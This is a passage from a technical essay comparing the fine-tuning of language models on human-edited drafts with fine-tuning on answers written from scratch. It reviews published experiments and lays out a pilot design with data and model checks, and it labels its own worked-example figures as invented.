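Their loss treats the two texts as separate examples, one right and one wrong. If $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$ measures how much training has raised the probability of a text, the simpler version of the loss is

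$$L = -\log \sigma(r(e)) - \log \sigma(-r(d))$$

Training on this loss pushes up the probability of the corrected solution with a strength of $1 - \sigma(r(e))$ and pushes down that of the wrong one with a strength of $\sigma(r(d))$. Both strengths start at 0.5, so the pushes on a shared opening cancel at first. Lin and Han argue that this concentrates training on the steps that differ. But the pushes keep canceling exactly only if $r(e)$ rises as much as $r(d)$ falls. If $r(e)$ reaches 2 while $r(d)$ is 0.5, the strengths are 0.12 and 0.62, and training pushes the shared opening down. Direct preference optimization avoids this problem because it applies the same strength to both texts.

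The table compares training methods on the same corrections. The second version of Lin and Han's loss shifts the boundary between right and wrong as training progresses.

| Training | Math | Connect Four | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8 | 10.9 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning on corrections | 50.5 | 14.1 | 80.0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 46.9 | 31.8 | 84.7 |
| Lin and Han's loss, simpler version | 51.5 | 31.1 | 85.8 |
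| Lin and Han's loss, shifted version | 52.1 | 36.0 | 84.8 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved math but made the model worse at following instructions. It also made the wrong solutions more likely, the same side effect that Berger and colleagues found in translation. Direct preference optimization preserved the model's other abilities but barely improved its math. Lin and Han's loss did well on both.

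Lin and Han attribute the lost abilities to fine-tuning's constant pressure, which continues even when the model is already 99 percent sure of an answer. But by the derivation for single tokens, the push on a token with a probability of 0.99 is only 0.01. Their better evidence is a version that used only the corrected solutions but measured their probability against the frozen copy. It scored 83.7 on following instructions, so the comparison with the frozen copy seems to be what preserves this ability. Its math score fell to 45.3, which suggests that the wrong solutions are needed too.

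These results may not carry over to human edits of chat answers. A program can check a math solution's final answer, so calling the draft wrong is fair. A chat draft that an editor shortened a little was probably acceptable already, and training the model to treat it as wrong could do harm. Lin and Han say that relative ranking is enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

### What neither text contains

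Preference pairs and token weights can't teach the model anything missing from both the draft and the edited answer. In the leap-year example, neither text explains why 2100 isn't a leap year, so no loss computed from them will train the model to explain it.

A developer could instead pair the draft with an answer written from scratch, but the differences are then much harder to interpret. Yao and colleagues tried this by treating independently written notes as edits of the model's drafts. On average, 45.59 percent of the tokens counted as changed, compared with 6.17 percent for real edits. Many of those differences would be only in wording, and penalizing the draft's version would teach the model to avoid good phrases. Extra processing reduced the share to 19.07 percent but lost about a fifth of the data. The penalty then raised word overlap on new notes only slightly, from 36.09 to 36.57.

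*The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) describes a similar problem in a method that trains a model to answer as it would with extra help in its prompt. When the help is a separately written solution, training pushes the model to change every token, even in steps it got right, because the solution differs from its own in phrasing and approach. A critique that followed the model's own steps worked better by 5.27 points. A developer with both kinds of demonstrations therefore has a reason to use edited answers in preference pairs, where small differences help locate the mistake, and to use the ordinary loss for answers written from scratch, because that loss doesn't treat the draft's wording as an error.

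## Models trained on edits and models trained on scratch answers

A developer who has edited drafts and answers written from scratch for the same prompts has to train a copy of the model on each dataset and compare the results to find out which produces the better assistant. The edited answers may have fewer errors and the scratch answers more variety, but these differences aren't enough to predict the result, because a model doesn't learn equally well from every good text.

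A well-controlled experiment would randomly assign prompts to editing or writing from scratch, use the same people for both, and collect the same number of answers. Two experiments from 2023 come fairly close, one on programs and one on summaries. They share several authors and used models far weaker than today's.

### Repaired programs

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used 974 short Python exercises for beginners. Each has a description, a reference program and three tests that a correct program must pass. CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, generated 30 programs for each exercise. For 321 exercises, none of the programs passed all three tests.

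Contractors then repaired its failures. For each exercise, they read up to ten failed programs, picked one that looked easy to fix, and wrote a few sentences on what was wrong and how to correct it. Next, they edited a copy of the program as little as they could to make it pass the tests. The researchers discarded a repair if it still failed a test, if the written feedback was wrong, or if the edit distance (the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced) was at least half the length of the longer program. This left repairs for 195 exercises.

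The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of CodeGen on different programs for the same 78 exercises and tested them on 100 others.

| Programs used for training | Passes in one attempt | Passes within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference programs | 22% | 63% |
| Human edits of failed programs | 33% | 68% |
| Model repairs guided by human feedback | 36% | 68% |
| Model repairs guided by model feedback | 19–25% | 55–59% |

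Programmers call these rates pass@1 and pass@10. If a model writes $n$ programs for an exercise and $c$ of them pass, the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen programs passes is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With 30 programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 is about 72 percent.

Training on human edits produced scores 11 points higher than training on the reference programs with one attempt, and 5 points higher with ten. With one attempt, training on the reference programs gave worse results than no fine-tuning. The ten-attempt scores are also evidence against the concern that edited data makes a model repetitive, at least for code. Ten nearly identical programs would pass or fail together, so a repetitive model would gain little from extra attempts.

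The model repairs guided by human feedback came from another copy of CodeGen, which was trained on 44 human repairs to fix programs using written feedback. The three-point lead of these repairs over the human edits could easily be chance, since there were only 100 test exercises. In the last row, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 wrote both the feedback and the repairs, but its feedback was often useless and sometimes included praise for broken code.

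An 11-point gap is harder to attribute to chance, although Chen, Scheurer and colleagues give no margins of error. Unequal tuning probably isn't the cause either, because they tuned the training settings separately for the human edits and the reference programs. But the two sets also differed in other ways. People other than the editors wrote the reference programs, under different instructions, and the editors had to explain each fault in writing before changing the code.

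The choice of exercises also favored editing. Contractors could skip an exercise if every failed program needed extensive work, and the 78 training exercises were ones where CodeGen had repaired a program using human feedback. This selection removed most of the exercises where starting again made more sense than editing.

The editing was also expensive. Contractors earned $23 per item and took 27 minutes on average, including time spent writing feedback. A competent programmer could solve many of these beginners' exercises from scratch in less time, though the researchers didn't time anyone doing so.

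### Improved summaries

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) used summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,000 training examples instead of 78. The edits came from a model. An OpenAI model drafted a summary, and a contractor described the summary's most important fault. The model then wrote five new versions using this feedback and chose the one most likely to have followed it. The contractor also wrote an ideal summary of the same post.

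The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on each kind of summary. Human judges then ranked the models' summaries of 698 new posts against summaries written by people. The table shows how often each model's summary won, with ties counting as half a win. The second evaluation compared the same summaries with a different set of competing summaries. The perplexities were calculated using GPT-3 before fine-tuning.

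| Summaries used for training | Perplexity | Wins, first evaluation | Wins, second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model drafts | 3.3 | 27.3% | not tested |
| Drafts improved by a model | 3.9 | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Written by contractors | 5.0 | 28.9% | 35.4% |

As training data, the improved drafts led by 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error, and by 0.6 in the second, so the result is a draw. This is surprising because the contractors' summaries were better texts. They covered the most important point in the feedback 74.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for the improved drafts. Scheurer and colleagues had also tuned the training settings on the contractors' summaries, which should, if anything, have given those summaries an advantage.

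But the contractors' summaries weren't strictly written from scratch. For each post, the same person compared two model summaries, criticized a third and wrote an ideal one, so they probably had the model's versions in mind while writing. This may also explain the 74 percent, since someone who has just criticized a summary for leaving out a divorce, for example, will remember to include it in their own.

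Contractors took 183 seconds on average to write feedback on a draft and 196 seconds to write a whole summary, so giving feedback saved almost no time for texts this short.

Training on improved drafts also changed the model more than the researchers expected, since they had assumed that text closer to GPT-3's own output would change it less. They measured the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The divergence from the original model was 1.10 after training on improved drafts, 0.83 after unedited drafts and 0.55 after contractors' summaries. The paper's discussion places the contractors' summaries in the middle, which contradicts these figures. The researchers sampled the text for this measurement without giving the models a post to summarize, so the figures provide little evidence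 of how much the summaries changed.

Selecting among a model's outputs improved results far more than the choice of training text did. When the model trained on improved drafts wrote 64 summaries of each post and a reward model picked one, the win rate in the second evaluation rose from 36.0 to 50.8 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues found something similar with literary paragraphs. A developer with a limited budget might do better spending it on human comparisons of outputs, which took contractors about a minute each, than on perfecting either kind of demonstration.

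### Text the model finds easy to predict

Both groups of researchers suggest that text close to the model's own output is easier to learn, which could explain why a model would learn as much from a worse summary as from a better one. If the model already assigns a fairly high probability to an answer, training can concentrate on what is new in it. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues found that more reference programs than repairs of either kind had a perplexity above 100, but the three distributions otherwise looked alike. They present the explanation as speculation.

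Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, tested this more directly on two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 answered 1,000 training questions and then paraphrased the answers. The researchers sorted the versions into two sets with the same content, one with low perplexity for the model being trained and one with high perplexity. In all 12 comparisons, training on the low-perplexity set led to a higher score on new questions of the same kind. The gap ranged from 0.1 to 10.7 points and was largest for Llama on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

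Paraphrasing could have made the answers worse as well as less predictable. The scores for Claude's low-perplexity sets are identical to those for its ordinary answers, so at least that half of the experiment seems to compare originals with paraphrases. A paraphrase that drops a step or words it clumsily would be a worse training example at any perplexity.

Ren and colleagues also tried something close to edited demonstrations. The model being trained drafted an answer, and GPT-4 copied the correct parts and changed the rest as little as possible. The table shows Mistral's percentage scores after training on each kind of answer.

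| Test | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Own drafts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Algebra | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 31.4 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 69.9 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Function writing (HumanEval) | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 40.9 |

Mistral did better on all five tests when trained on drafts corrected by GPT-4 than when trained on human answers. Llama did better on four and tied on the fifth. The corrected drafts led to better results even though GPT-4 often failed to fix a mistake, which left some of the answers wrong. In math, training on the human answers barely improved Mistral.

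Editing chat answers probably won't produce gains this large, because the human answers in these collections are unusually terse. In algebra they averaged 162 tokens, half the length of GPT-4's. Mistral and Llama had already learned to work through problems in small steps, and training on a thousand short solutions may have taught them to skip some. Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by having GPT-4 expand the human solutions while keeping their style. Trained on the expanded solutions, Mistral scored 50.6 on GSM8K, about seven points higher than with the original human answers but nine lower than with GPT-4's own, although the expanded solutions were the longest of the three. So more detail accounts for part of the gap, and something about the style or logic of the human solutions accounts for the rest.

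Corrected drafts from a different model can also work. Mistral learned about as well from corrected Llama drafts as from its own, and did better with Llama's on three of the five tests. This fits a looser version of the explanation, in which demonstrations help if they resemble model-written text in general. But being written by a model isn't enough, since training CodeGen on text-davinci-002's repairs in the programming experiment didn't improve it.

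If predictable wording helps, a developer could also reverse the order and have a model rephrase a person's answer. Ren and colleagues had Mistral rewrite human solutions in its own style and kept the rewrites that still reached the right result, which was 74 percent of them on GSM8K. Mistral scored 51.0 when trained on these rewrites and 43.4 when trained on the original human solutions. This order also protects the content from anchoring, because the person writes the answer before a model rephrases it.

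*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a later attempt at this that gained less. Language models edited human-written solutions to add the habits of reasoning models. Training on the edited solutions raised accuracy slightly, to the level of an ordinary model without those habits. The researchers think the edits made the solutions more consistent in structure but couldn't supply the kind of reasoning the human solutions lacked.

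### What the model forgets

Fine-tuning on one kind of task can make a model worse at others, and human-written answers look weakest on this measure. Mistral solved 41.3 percent of the GSM8K problems before fine-tuning. After Ren and colleagues trained it on algebra solutions, it solved 26.4 percent if the solutions were written by humans and 55.3 percent if they were written by GPT-4. Llama's score fell from 35.0 to 13.2 percent after training on human answers to common-sense questions, but rose slightly after training on GPT-4's answers.

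*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger gap. Mistral solved 7.6 percent of the GSM8K problems after training on the reference answers to DROP, a reading-comprehension set, and 54.2 percent after training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions. When models were tested on the task they were trained for, however, those trained on the reference answers usually did better. They scored 1.5 points higher on ECQA and 2.9 points higher on WinoGrande, another common-sense test, though on DROP the models trained on GPT-4o's answers did clearly better.

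Reference answers in reading comprehension are often only a few words long, so a model trained on a thousand of them learns to answer with a short phrase, which makes it much worse at math. Full explanations written from scratch wouldn't cause that kind of damage. The comparison is a good reason not to train a chat model on bare labels, but it is weak evidence that edited explanations are better than ones written from scratch.

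*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of terse human answers by using only answers written by models. It compared training on a larger model's answers with training on the model's own answers, keeping only correct ones. It also tested reinforcement learning, which trains on answers the model has just produced.

Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.2 points at following instructions after fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, but lost 27.8 points on average across other tasks. With reinforcement learning, it gained 18.4 and lost 3.4. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern with smaller losses. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the gain.

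The model's own answers reduced the forgetting only if they were fresh. When the researchers generated them all before training began, the model still forgot much more than with reinforcement learning. As training changes a model, its earlier answers no longer quite match what it would write. When the model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned the target task about as well.

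Edited demonstrations are stale in this way. An editor corrects a model's draft, but after training on half the dataset, the model would write something else. Nobody can re-edit a whole dataset for every training pass, so collecting edits in several rounds, each with new drafts from the latest model, is a practical compromise. Meta's procedure for Llama 3 worked roughly like that. Chen, Razin and colleagues filtered answers automatically and tested no human edits, so it is a guess that rounds would help with edited data.

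A cheaper protection is to mix in examples of what the model could already do. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model learning a series of tasks answers some old prompts again, and its best answers are added to the training data. The researchers attribute the method's success mainly to using the model's own answers. But replaying the model's low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the original training examples, so using the model's own answers doesn't make up for poor quality. By the same reasoning, the familiar wording of an edited draft doesn't make up for mistakes the editor leaves in.

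### Facts the model doesn't know

Even an answer written exactly as the model would write it may state something the model has never learned.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how such facts affect a model. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S simple questions, such as where a town is or who founded a company, and counted a fact as unknown if the model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on questions outside the training set.

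The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula describes the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and $u$ is the same share for unknown facts. Suppose half the training facts are unknown. When the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, the formula gives 40.6 percent accuracy. If training continues until the model has learned the unknown facts too, this falls to 36.4 percent.

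Stopping training early avoids most of the harm from unknown facts. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped after 5 to 10 passes through the data, where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference. The accuracy of a model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5 percent at that point to 25.8 percent after 50 passes. The best single category to train on was facts the model got right on only some attempts, which gave 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent for the facts it knew best.

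Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in the newer Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest Qwen model's accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak when it was trained on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, but stayed level when it was trained only on known facts.

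The damage seems to come from interference between similar facts. When the researchers taught the model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they used random codes instead of names, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also reports that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged a model's knowledge of earlier ones, while the model learned the new facts much more slowly. Mixing old facts back into the data helped only partly.

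Kaplan and colleagues found two remedies. The first adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions close to those of a lightly trained earlier copy. It cut the loss from 15 points to about 2 while still letting the model learn the new facts. The second updates only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and freezes the rest of the network. The model then learned how to answer but picked up only 1 percent of the new facts. In tests with 15,000 training examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with normal fine-tuning, 1.7 with the penalty and 0.9 with freezing. Freezing also slightly lowered the answers' scores from the model that judged them.

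These results bear on editing because a model that drafts its own training answers mostly states things it can already produce. The parts an editor keeps should therefore contain fewer unfamiliar facts than an answer written from scratch. Corrections can still add unfamiliar facts. For example, if the draft got a date wrong, the model quite likely doesn't know the right one. Drafts from a stronger model lose the advantage of familiarity, because they include facts that the model being trained may not know.

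Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closest to testing this with recent models. They started from 3,468 prompts and answers that volunteers had written for the Open Assistant project, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on several versions of the answers. In two versions, the model's own drafts replaced the human answers wherever a prompt required factual knowledge. One used the drafts unchanged. For the other, GPT-4o mini checked each claim in the drafts against Wikipedia and wrote a new answer from the claims that Wikipedia supported. For two more versions, they started from the human answers and removed claims that seemed to fall outside the model's knowledge.

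The table shows the percentage of each trained model's claims that had support when it wrote on 500 varied subjects and wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The last column shows how many biographies each model declined to write.

| Answers used for training | Varied subjects | Biographies | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 76.6% | 36.0% | 4 |
| Model's own drafts | 73.0% | 34.0% | 6 |
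| Own drafts, rewritten from checked claims | 80.1% | 42.3% | 6 |
| Human answers without low-probability claims | 81.2% | 45.1% | 3 |
| Human answers without claims the model can't recall | 84.2% | 56.2% | 252 |

Unedited drafts did slightly worse than human answers, so closeness alone didn't make the model more accurate. Checking the drafts improved accuracy. The checked drafts were the nearest thing in the experiment to edited demonstrations, and they beat the human answers by 3.5 points on varied subjects and 6.3 on biographies. But the editor was a model that wrote each answer anew, so little of the draft's wording would have survived. The drafting model had also expanded its drafts before the check, and without that step the advantage on biographies shrank to 1.8 points.

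The best results came from human-written answers after removing factual claims that the model could not reliably recall. To find these claims, Becker and colleagues turned each factual claim into five questions and sampled two answers to each from the model before fine-tuning. They kept a claim if at least two questions produced a supporting answer and no more than two produced a contradicting one. About 79 percent of the claims passed, so this small model could not reliably recall roughly one in five facts in an ordinary human-written answer. A larger model would presumably know more of them.

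The trained model became more accurate and more cautious. It declined half the biographies, and the ones it wrote contained about half as many supported claims as those written after training on the full human answers. It mostly declined to write about people whom the ordinary model got wrong, but it also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Training on the pruned human answers gave an average score of 68.9 on a general set of benchmarks, compared with 68.2 for the checked drafts and 69.8 for the original answers.

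In a further experiment, the researchers kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and varied only which facts the other answers contained. When the model already knew all of those facts, 51.8 percent of the claims in its biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5 percent when it knew half of them and 39.1 percent when it knew none, so replacing only half of the unknown facts barely helped. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but the resulting models declined to write 214, 13 and 4 biographies respectively. The models seem to have learned when to refuse from the answers that weren't refusals. If those answers often stated facts a model didn't know, it seems to have learned to answer even when it lacked the knowledge.

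An editor who finds a wrong dose in a model's answer can look up the right one or delete the dose. Correcting it serves the reader better, but the shorter answer may be a safer training example because it doesn't teach the model to state a dose it can't recall. A developer who needs the assistant to know the dose would do better to give it a reference to consult than to rely on one corrected sentence among thousands.

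## Checking an edited dataset and the model trained on it

A developer can run a pilot on a few hundred prompts to find out whether editing will work for its own prompts, contractors and drafting model. It can't learn this from published averages. The pilot has to separate the effects of careless editing from those of bad drafts, and translation research offers a good template for doing so.

### The DivEMT design

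*DivEMT* compares translating from scratch with editing drafts from two systems, Google Translate and the open-source model mBART-50. Eighteen professionals, three per language, translated the same short English documents into Arabic, Dutch, Italian, Turkish, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

For each document, one of the three translators worked from scratch, another edited Google's draft, and the third edited mBART-50's. The researchers rotated these roles at random between documents, so every translator did all three kinds of work, and each language has all three versions of every document. Translators didn't know that the drafts came from two systems. They could delete a hopeless draft and start again, but not routinely. After a short warm-up, the researchers replaced two Italian translators whose logs showed heavy copying and pasting, one of whom had refused to continue.

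Translators changed mBART-50's drafts more than Google's in every language. Edit rates were highest in Ukrainian with both systems and among the lowest in Dutch and Italian. In Dutch and Italian, translators left about 25 percent of Google's sentences unchanged, compared with 3 percent in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Editing Google's drafts instead of translating from scratch raised the median speed by 119 percent in Dutch but only 32 percent in Vietnamese.

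After allowing for the text and the method, the slowest Dutch translator took about 2.5 times as long as the fastest. With only three translators per language, some of the differences between languages may be differences between people. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the finished translations, so a developer collecting training data would have to add a quality check.

### The same design for chat answers

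Suppose a developer has 600 prompts and 12 contractors. It splits the contractors into four teams of three and randomly assigns 150 prompts to each team. For each prompt, one person writes an answer from scratch, one edits a draft from model A, and one edits a draft from model B. The roles rotate so that each contractor produces 50 answers of each kind. The developer ends up with three sets of 600 answers to the same prompts.

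A simple way to describe any measurement of an answer, such as its length, is

$$y = \mu + m + a + b + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $m$ the effect of the method (scratch, A or B), $a$ the effect of the contractor, $b$ the effect of the prompt, and $\varepsilon$ everything else. If one contractor always writes 30 words less than the others, that lowers the average of all three sets equally and leaves the differences between them intact. The formula doesn't allow for some people anchoring more than others, so the developer should also calculate the differences for each contractor separately.

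Because the drafts come from two models and go to editors at random, the developer can also trace a recurring phrase to a model or a contractor.

The teams should also be comparable. Sarti and colleagues gave their translation editors a trial task, ranked them as fast, average or slow, and randomly picked editors from each group for every condition. A developer could put one contractor of each speed on every team.

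### Checks on the data

**Share of drafts left unchanged.** The gap between Dutch and Ukrainian suggests that no single share is right for every project. Sarti and colleagues found that whether a machine translation was left unchanged depended strongly on who was editing. It is a bad sign if one contractor approves far more drafts than others who received a random selection from the same models, or if an editor approves a weak model's drafts as often as a strong one's.

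Some people also change text whether or not it needs changing. In Fischer and Läubli's mix of human and machine translations, professionals changed 25 percent of the machine-translated English segments and 13 percent of the human-translated ones. In Italian, they changed 20 percent of the machine-translated segments and 27 percent of the human-translated ones, a difference that could be chance. To check for this habit, a developer could mix a few good answers written from scratch in with the model's drafts. An editor who changes these answers as much as the drafts is probably following personal taste.

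The developer divides each draft into fifths and calculates an edit rate for each. A rate that falls from 25 percent in the first fifth to 5 percent in the last suggests that editors stop reading carefully. Some decline is natural if the drafts open with pleasantries that editors delete, so it helps to check whether editors also miss planted errors more often near the end than near the start.

**Similarity to the draft and to the editor's own writing.** An edited answer will resemble its own draft simply because both answer the same prompt. A fairer comparison uses different prompts and a style model, trained to give high similarity scores to texts by the same author. Let $s$ be the average similarity, $d$ a draft, $e$ an edited answer, and $h$ and $h'$ two scratch answers by the same editor. Then

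$$r = \frac{s(e,h) - s(d,h)}{s(h',h) - s(d,h)}$$

is the share of the distance that editing covered. If drafts score 0.40 against the editor's own writing, edited answers 0.52, and other scratch answers by the same person 0.70, then $r$ is 0.12/0.30, or 40 percent. A value near zero is bad if the developer was paying for human style, but harmless if it wanted to keep the model's.

The developer needs more than editors' own judgment of whether a text sounds like them. When Baumler and colleagues compared people's edited and unaided writing, the edited texts were closer in style to the model's. They were also closer to other participants' edited texts than to the same person's unaided writing. Yet participants rated their edited and unaided texts as equally representative of their own style.

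To check for repetitive openings, the developer counts how many answers share the most common first four words, counting refusals separately. A bad result would be an opening that accounts for 20 percent of the edited answers and 3 percent of those written from scratch. The type-token ratio would barely differ between the two sets.

**Survival of planted errors.** Before editing starts, the developer adds known errors to some drafts. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 in their machine translations, for example by swapping numbers or removing a negation. Each error went to six editors working without highlights, who corrected 44 percent overall. Editors with highlights corrected 60 to 63 percent. All six editors without highlights removed an invented addition, but they all left the same three of the four wrong acronyms uncorrected.

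Some errors are much easier to spot than others, so a developer should plant several kinds and count how many of each survive editing. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, made by deleting a necessary step or warning. The result is bad if the survival rate is above the limit the developer set beforehand. Before training, the developer must correct the planted errors that survived.

### Checks on the trained models

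The developer then trains a copy of the model on each of the three sets, and another on unedited drafts. If the copy trained on unedited drafts does as well as the copies trained on edited answers, the editing added little. The developer needs to repeat each run a few times with the examples in a different random order, since two runs on the same data can give noticeably different models.

To check task quality, people who wrote none of the training data compare answers to new prompts from the model trained on edits and the model trained on answers written from scratch, without knowing which model wrote which. The result is bad if the model trained on edits loses clearly more often than it wins.

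To measure variety, the developer samples 20 answers to each of 100 prompts from every model, at the same temperature, and counts the distinct openings and recommendations. Both counts are needed because answers that open differently can still give the same advice. If the counts are clearly lower for the model trained on edited answers than for the one trained on answers written from scratch, the edited data has narrowed the range of the model's answers.

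An over-refusal test needs harmless requests that sound dangerous and requests that are harmful. A model trained on edits fails if it refuses many more of the harmless requests than the model trained on answers written from scratch does. A low refusal rate is not a success if the model also answers the harmful requests.

Finally, the developer sets aside some drafts with factual errors and their edited corrections, keeping both out of training, and compares the log-probability per token that the trained model assigns to each version. If the uncorrected version still scores higher in half the pairs, fine-tuning has done little to shift probability from the model's mistakes to the corrections.

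### Reference answers made by editing

Many automatic tests score an answer by its similarity to a reference answer. If people made the reference by editing one model's draft, that model's answers score higher because the reference keeps some of the model's wording.

This happened by accident in a 2020 translation competition. The organizers had told agencies to write the reference translations from scratch, but one agency edited the output of a competing system, ONLINE-B. Kloudová, Bojar and Popel (2021) exposed the editing in *Detecting Post-edited References and Their Effect on Human Evaluation* and commissioned two independent references. The table compares ONLINE-B with the system that human judges rated best. The first three rows are BLEU scores.

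| Measure | ONLINE-B | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with edited reference | 41.1 | 35.9 |
| Overlap with first independent reference | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Overlap with second independent reference | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| Human rating | 70.5 | 82.8 |

Human judges gave the edited reference translation a score of 85.6, significantly better than any competing system. A team can therefore approve every edited reference as excellent and still get the ranking wrong.

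The bias toward the system whose output was edited can almost reverse a ranking. In *Potential and Limits of Using Post-edits as Reference Translations for MT Evaluation*, Popović, Arčan and Lommel (2016) scored four systems against edited versions of each one's output. Every system scored highest against its own edits. When the references were edits of output from the system that people ranked last, that system came first, and the two that people liked best came third and fourth. Using all four edited versions together as references restored the human ranking.

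*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compared the agency's reference with three others. On average, automatic scores based on the agency's reference agreed least with human judgments. That reference was also the lowest in quality, so the bias may not be the only cause. Editing human-written references usually improved agreement, which suggests that the problem comes from starting with a competitor's output.

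The problem extends to fine-tuned models. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) trained a model on edits that Amazon had collected for older English-to-Hindi systems. The edits were closer to the old system's output in 55.3 percent of segments and closer to the new model's in 23.7 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's overlap with edited references by 8.4 points, but the share of translations that passed all seven quality checks rose by only 1.8 points. Their own training method raised that share by 14.9 points, while overlap fell by one point. The two measures diverged partly because the style guide called for everyday borrowed words, such as a Hindi spelling of "enter", where the edited references had formal ones.

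A language model was the judge in those seven checks, but professional translators found a similar gain of 13.8 points on a smaller sample. In a comparison of edited and from-scratch training data, edited references would similarly inflate the scores of the model trained on edits, especially if the same model drafted both the references and the edited training data.

Human judges may have the same bias if they see a reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) describes the concern that judges overrate translations that resemble the reference and mark down correct ones that don't. The safest test for a chat model is a blind comparison with no reference. If a developer needs references, several people outside the training project should write them from scratch.

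Kloudová and colleagues' detection method can also check the scratch set for undisclosed chatbot use. They compared the reference with ONLINE-B and with the better system, and found it closer to ONLINE-B in 104 of 130 documents. Shared mistakes were further evidence. For example, ONLINE-B and the reference both misspelled the company name "Endeavor" as "Endeavour".

### A worked example

Suppose the developer with 12 contractors is building a home-repair assistant. It plants errors in 120 of the 1,200 drafts (60 false statements and 60 omissions), so each contractor gets five of each kind. It sets its limits before seeing any results. All the numbers are invented.

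| Check | Scratch | Edited from A | Edited from B | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts left unchanged, highest for any editor | – | 22% | 18% | at most 30% |
| Edit rate, first and last fifth | – | 26%, 8% | 27%, 15% | last at least half of first |
| Style distance covered, $r$ | – | 30% | 45% | at least 40% |
| Most common opening | 3% | 21% | 8% | at most 10% |
| False statements missed | – | 13 of 30 | 11 of 30 | at most 25% |
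| Omissions missed | – | 20 of 30 | 19 of 30 | at most 25% |
| Wins against scratch-trained model | – | 57% | 53% | at least 45% |
| Different openings in 20 samples | 12 | 6 | 9 | at least 8 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 13% | 7% | at most 10% |
| Uncorrected draft more likely | 50% | 46% | 34% | at most 40% |

Win rate alone favors model A's drafts, but the 4-point lead could be chance, because with 300 comparisons each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. A's drafts also fail on openings, variety and refusals. These failures matter to users, but judges are unlikely to notice them when comparing one answer at a time. The copy trained on B's unedited drafts won 44 percent of its comparisons, so editing B's drafts appears to have helped.

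The editors missed 24 of the 60 false statements, or 40 percent. To see how far chance could have moved that figure, the developer calculates a 95 percent Wilson interval, which works well for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.4$, $n = 60$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from 29 to 53 percent. This assumes the 60 errors are independent, but a careless editor will miss several. If the correlation between errors seen by the same editor is 0.1, the 60 errors carry about as much information as $60/(1 + 4 \times 0.1) \approx 43$ independent ones, and the interval widens to between 27 and 55 percent, which is still entirely above the 25 percent limit.

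The miss rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors are left in the data. Suppose the editors corrected 36 real factual errors in B's drafts. If they caught 60 percent, the drafts had about 60 errors and 24 remain. The wider interval puts the number remaining between about 13 and 44. The true number may be higher, because a model's mistakes tend to sound plausible and so are probably harder to spot than planted ones.

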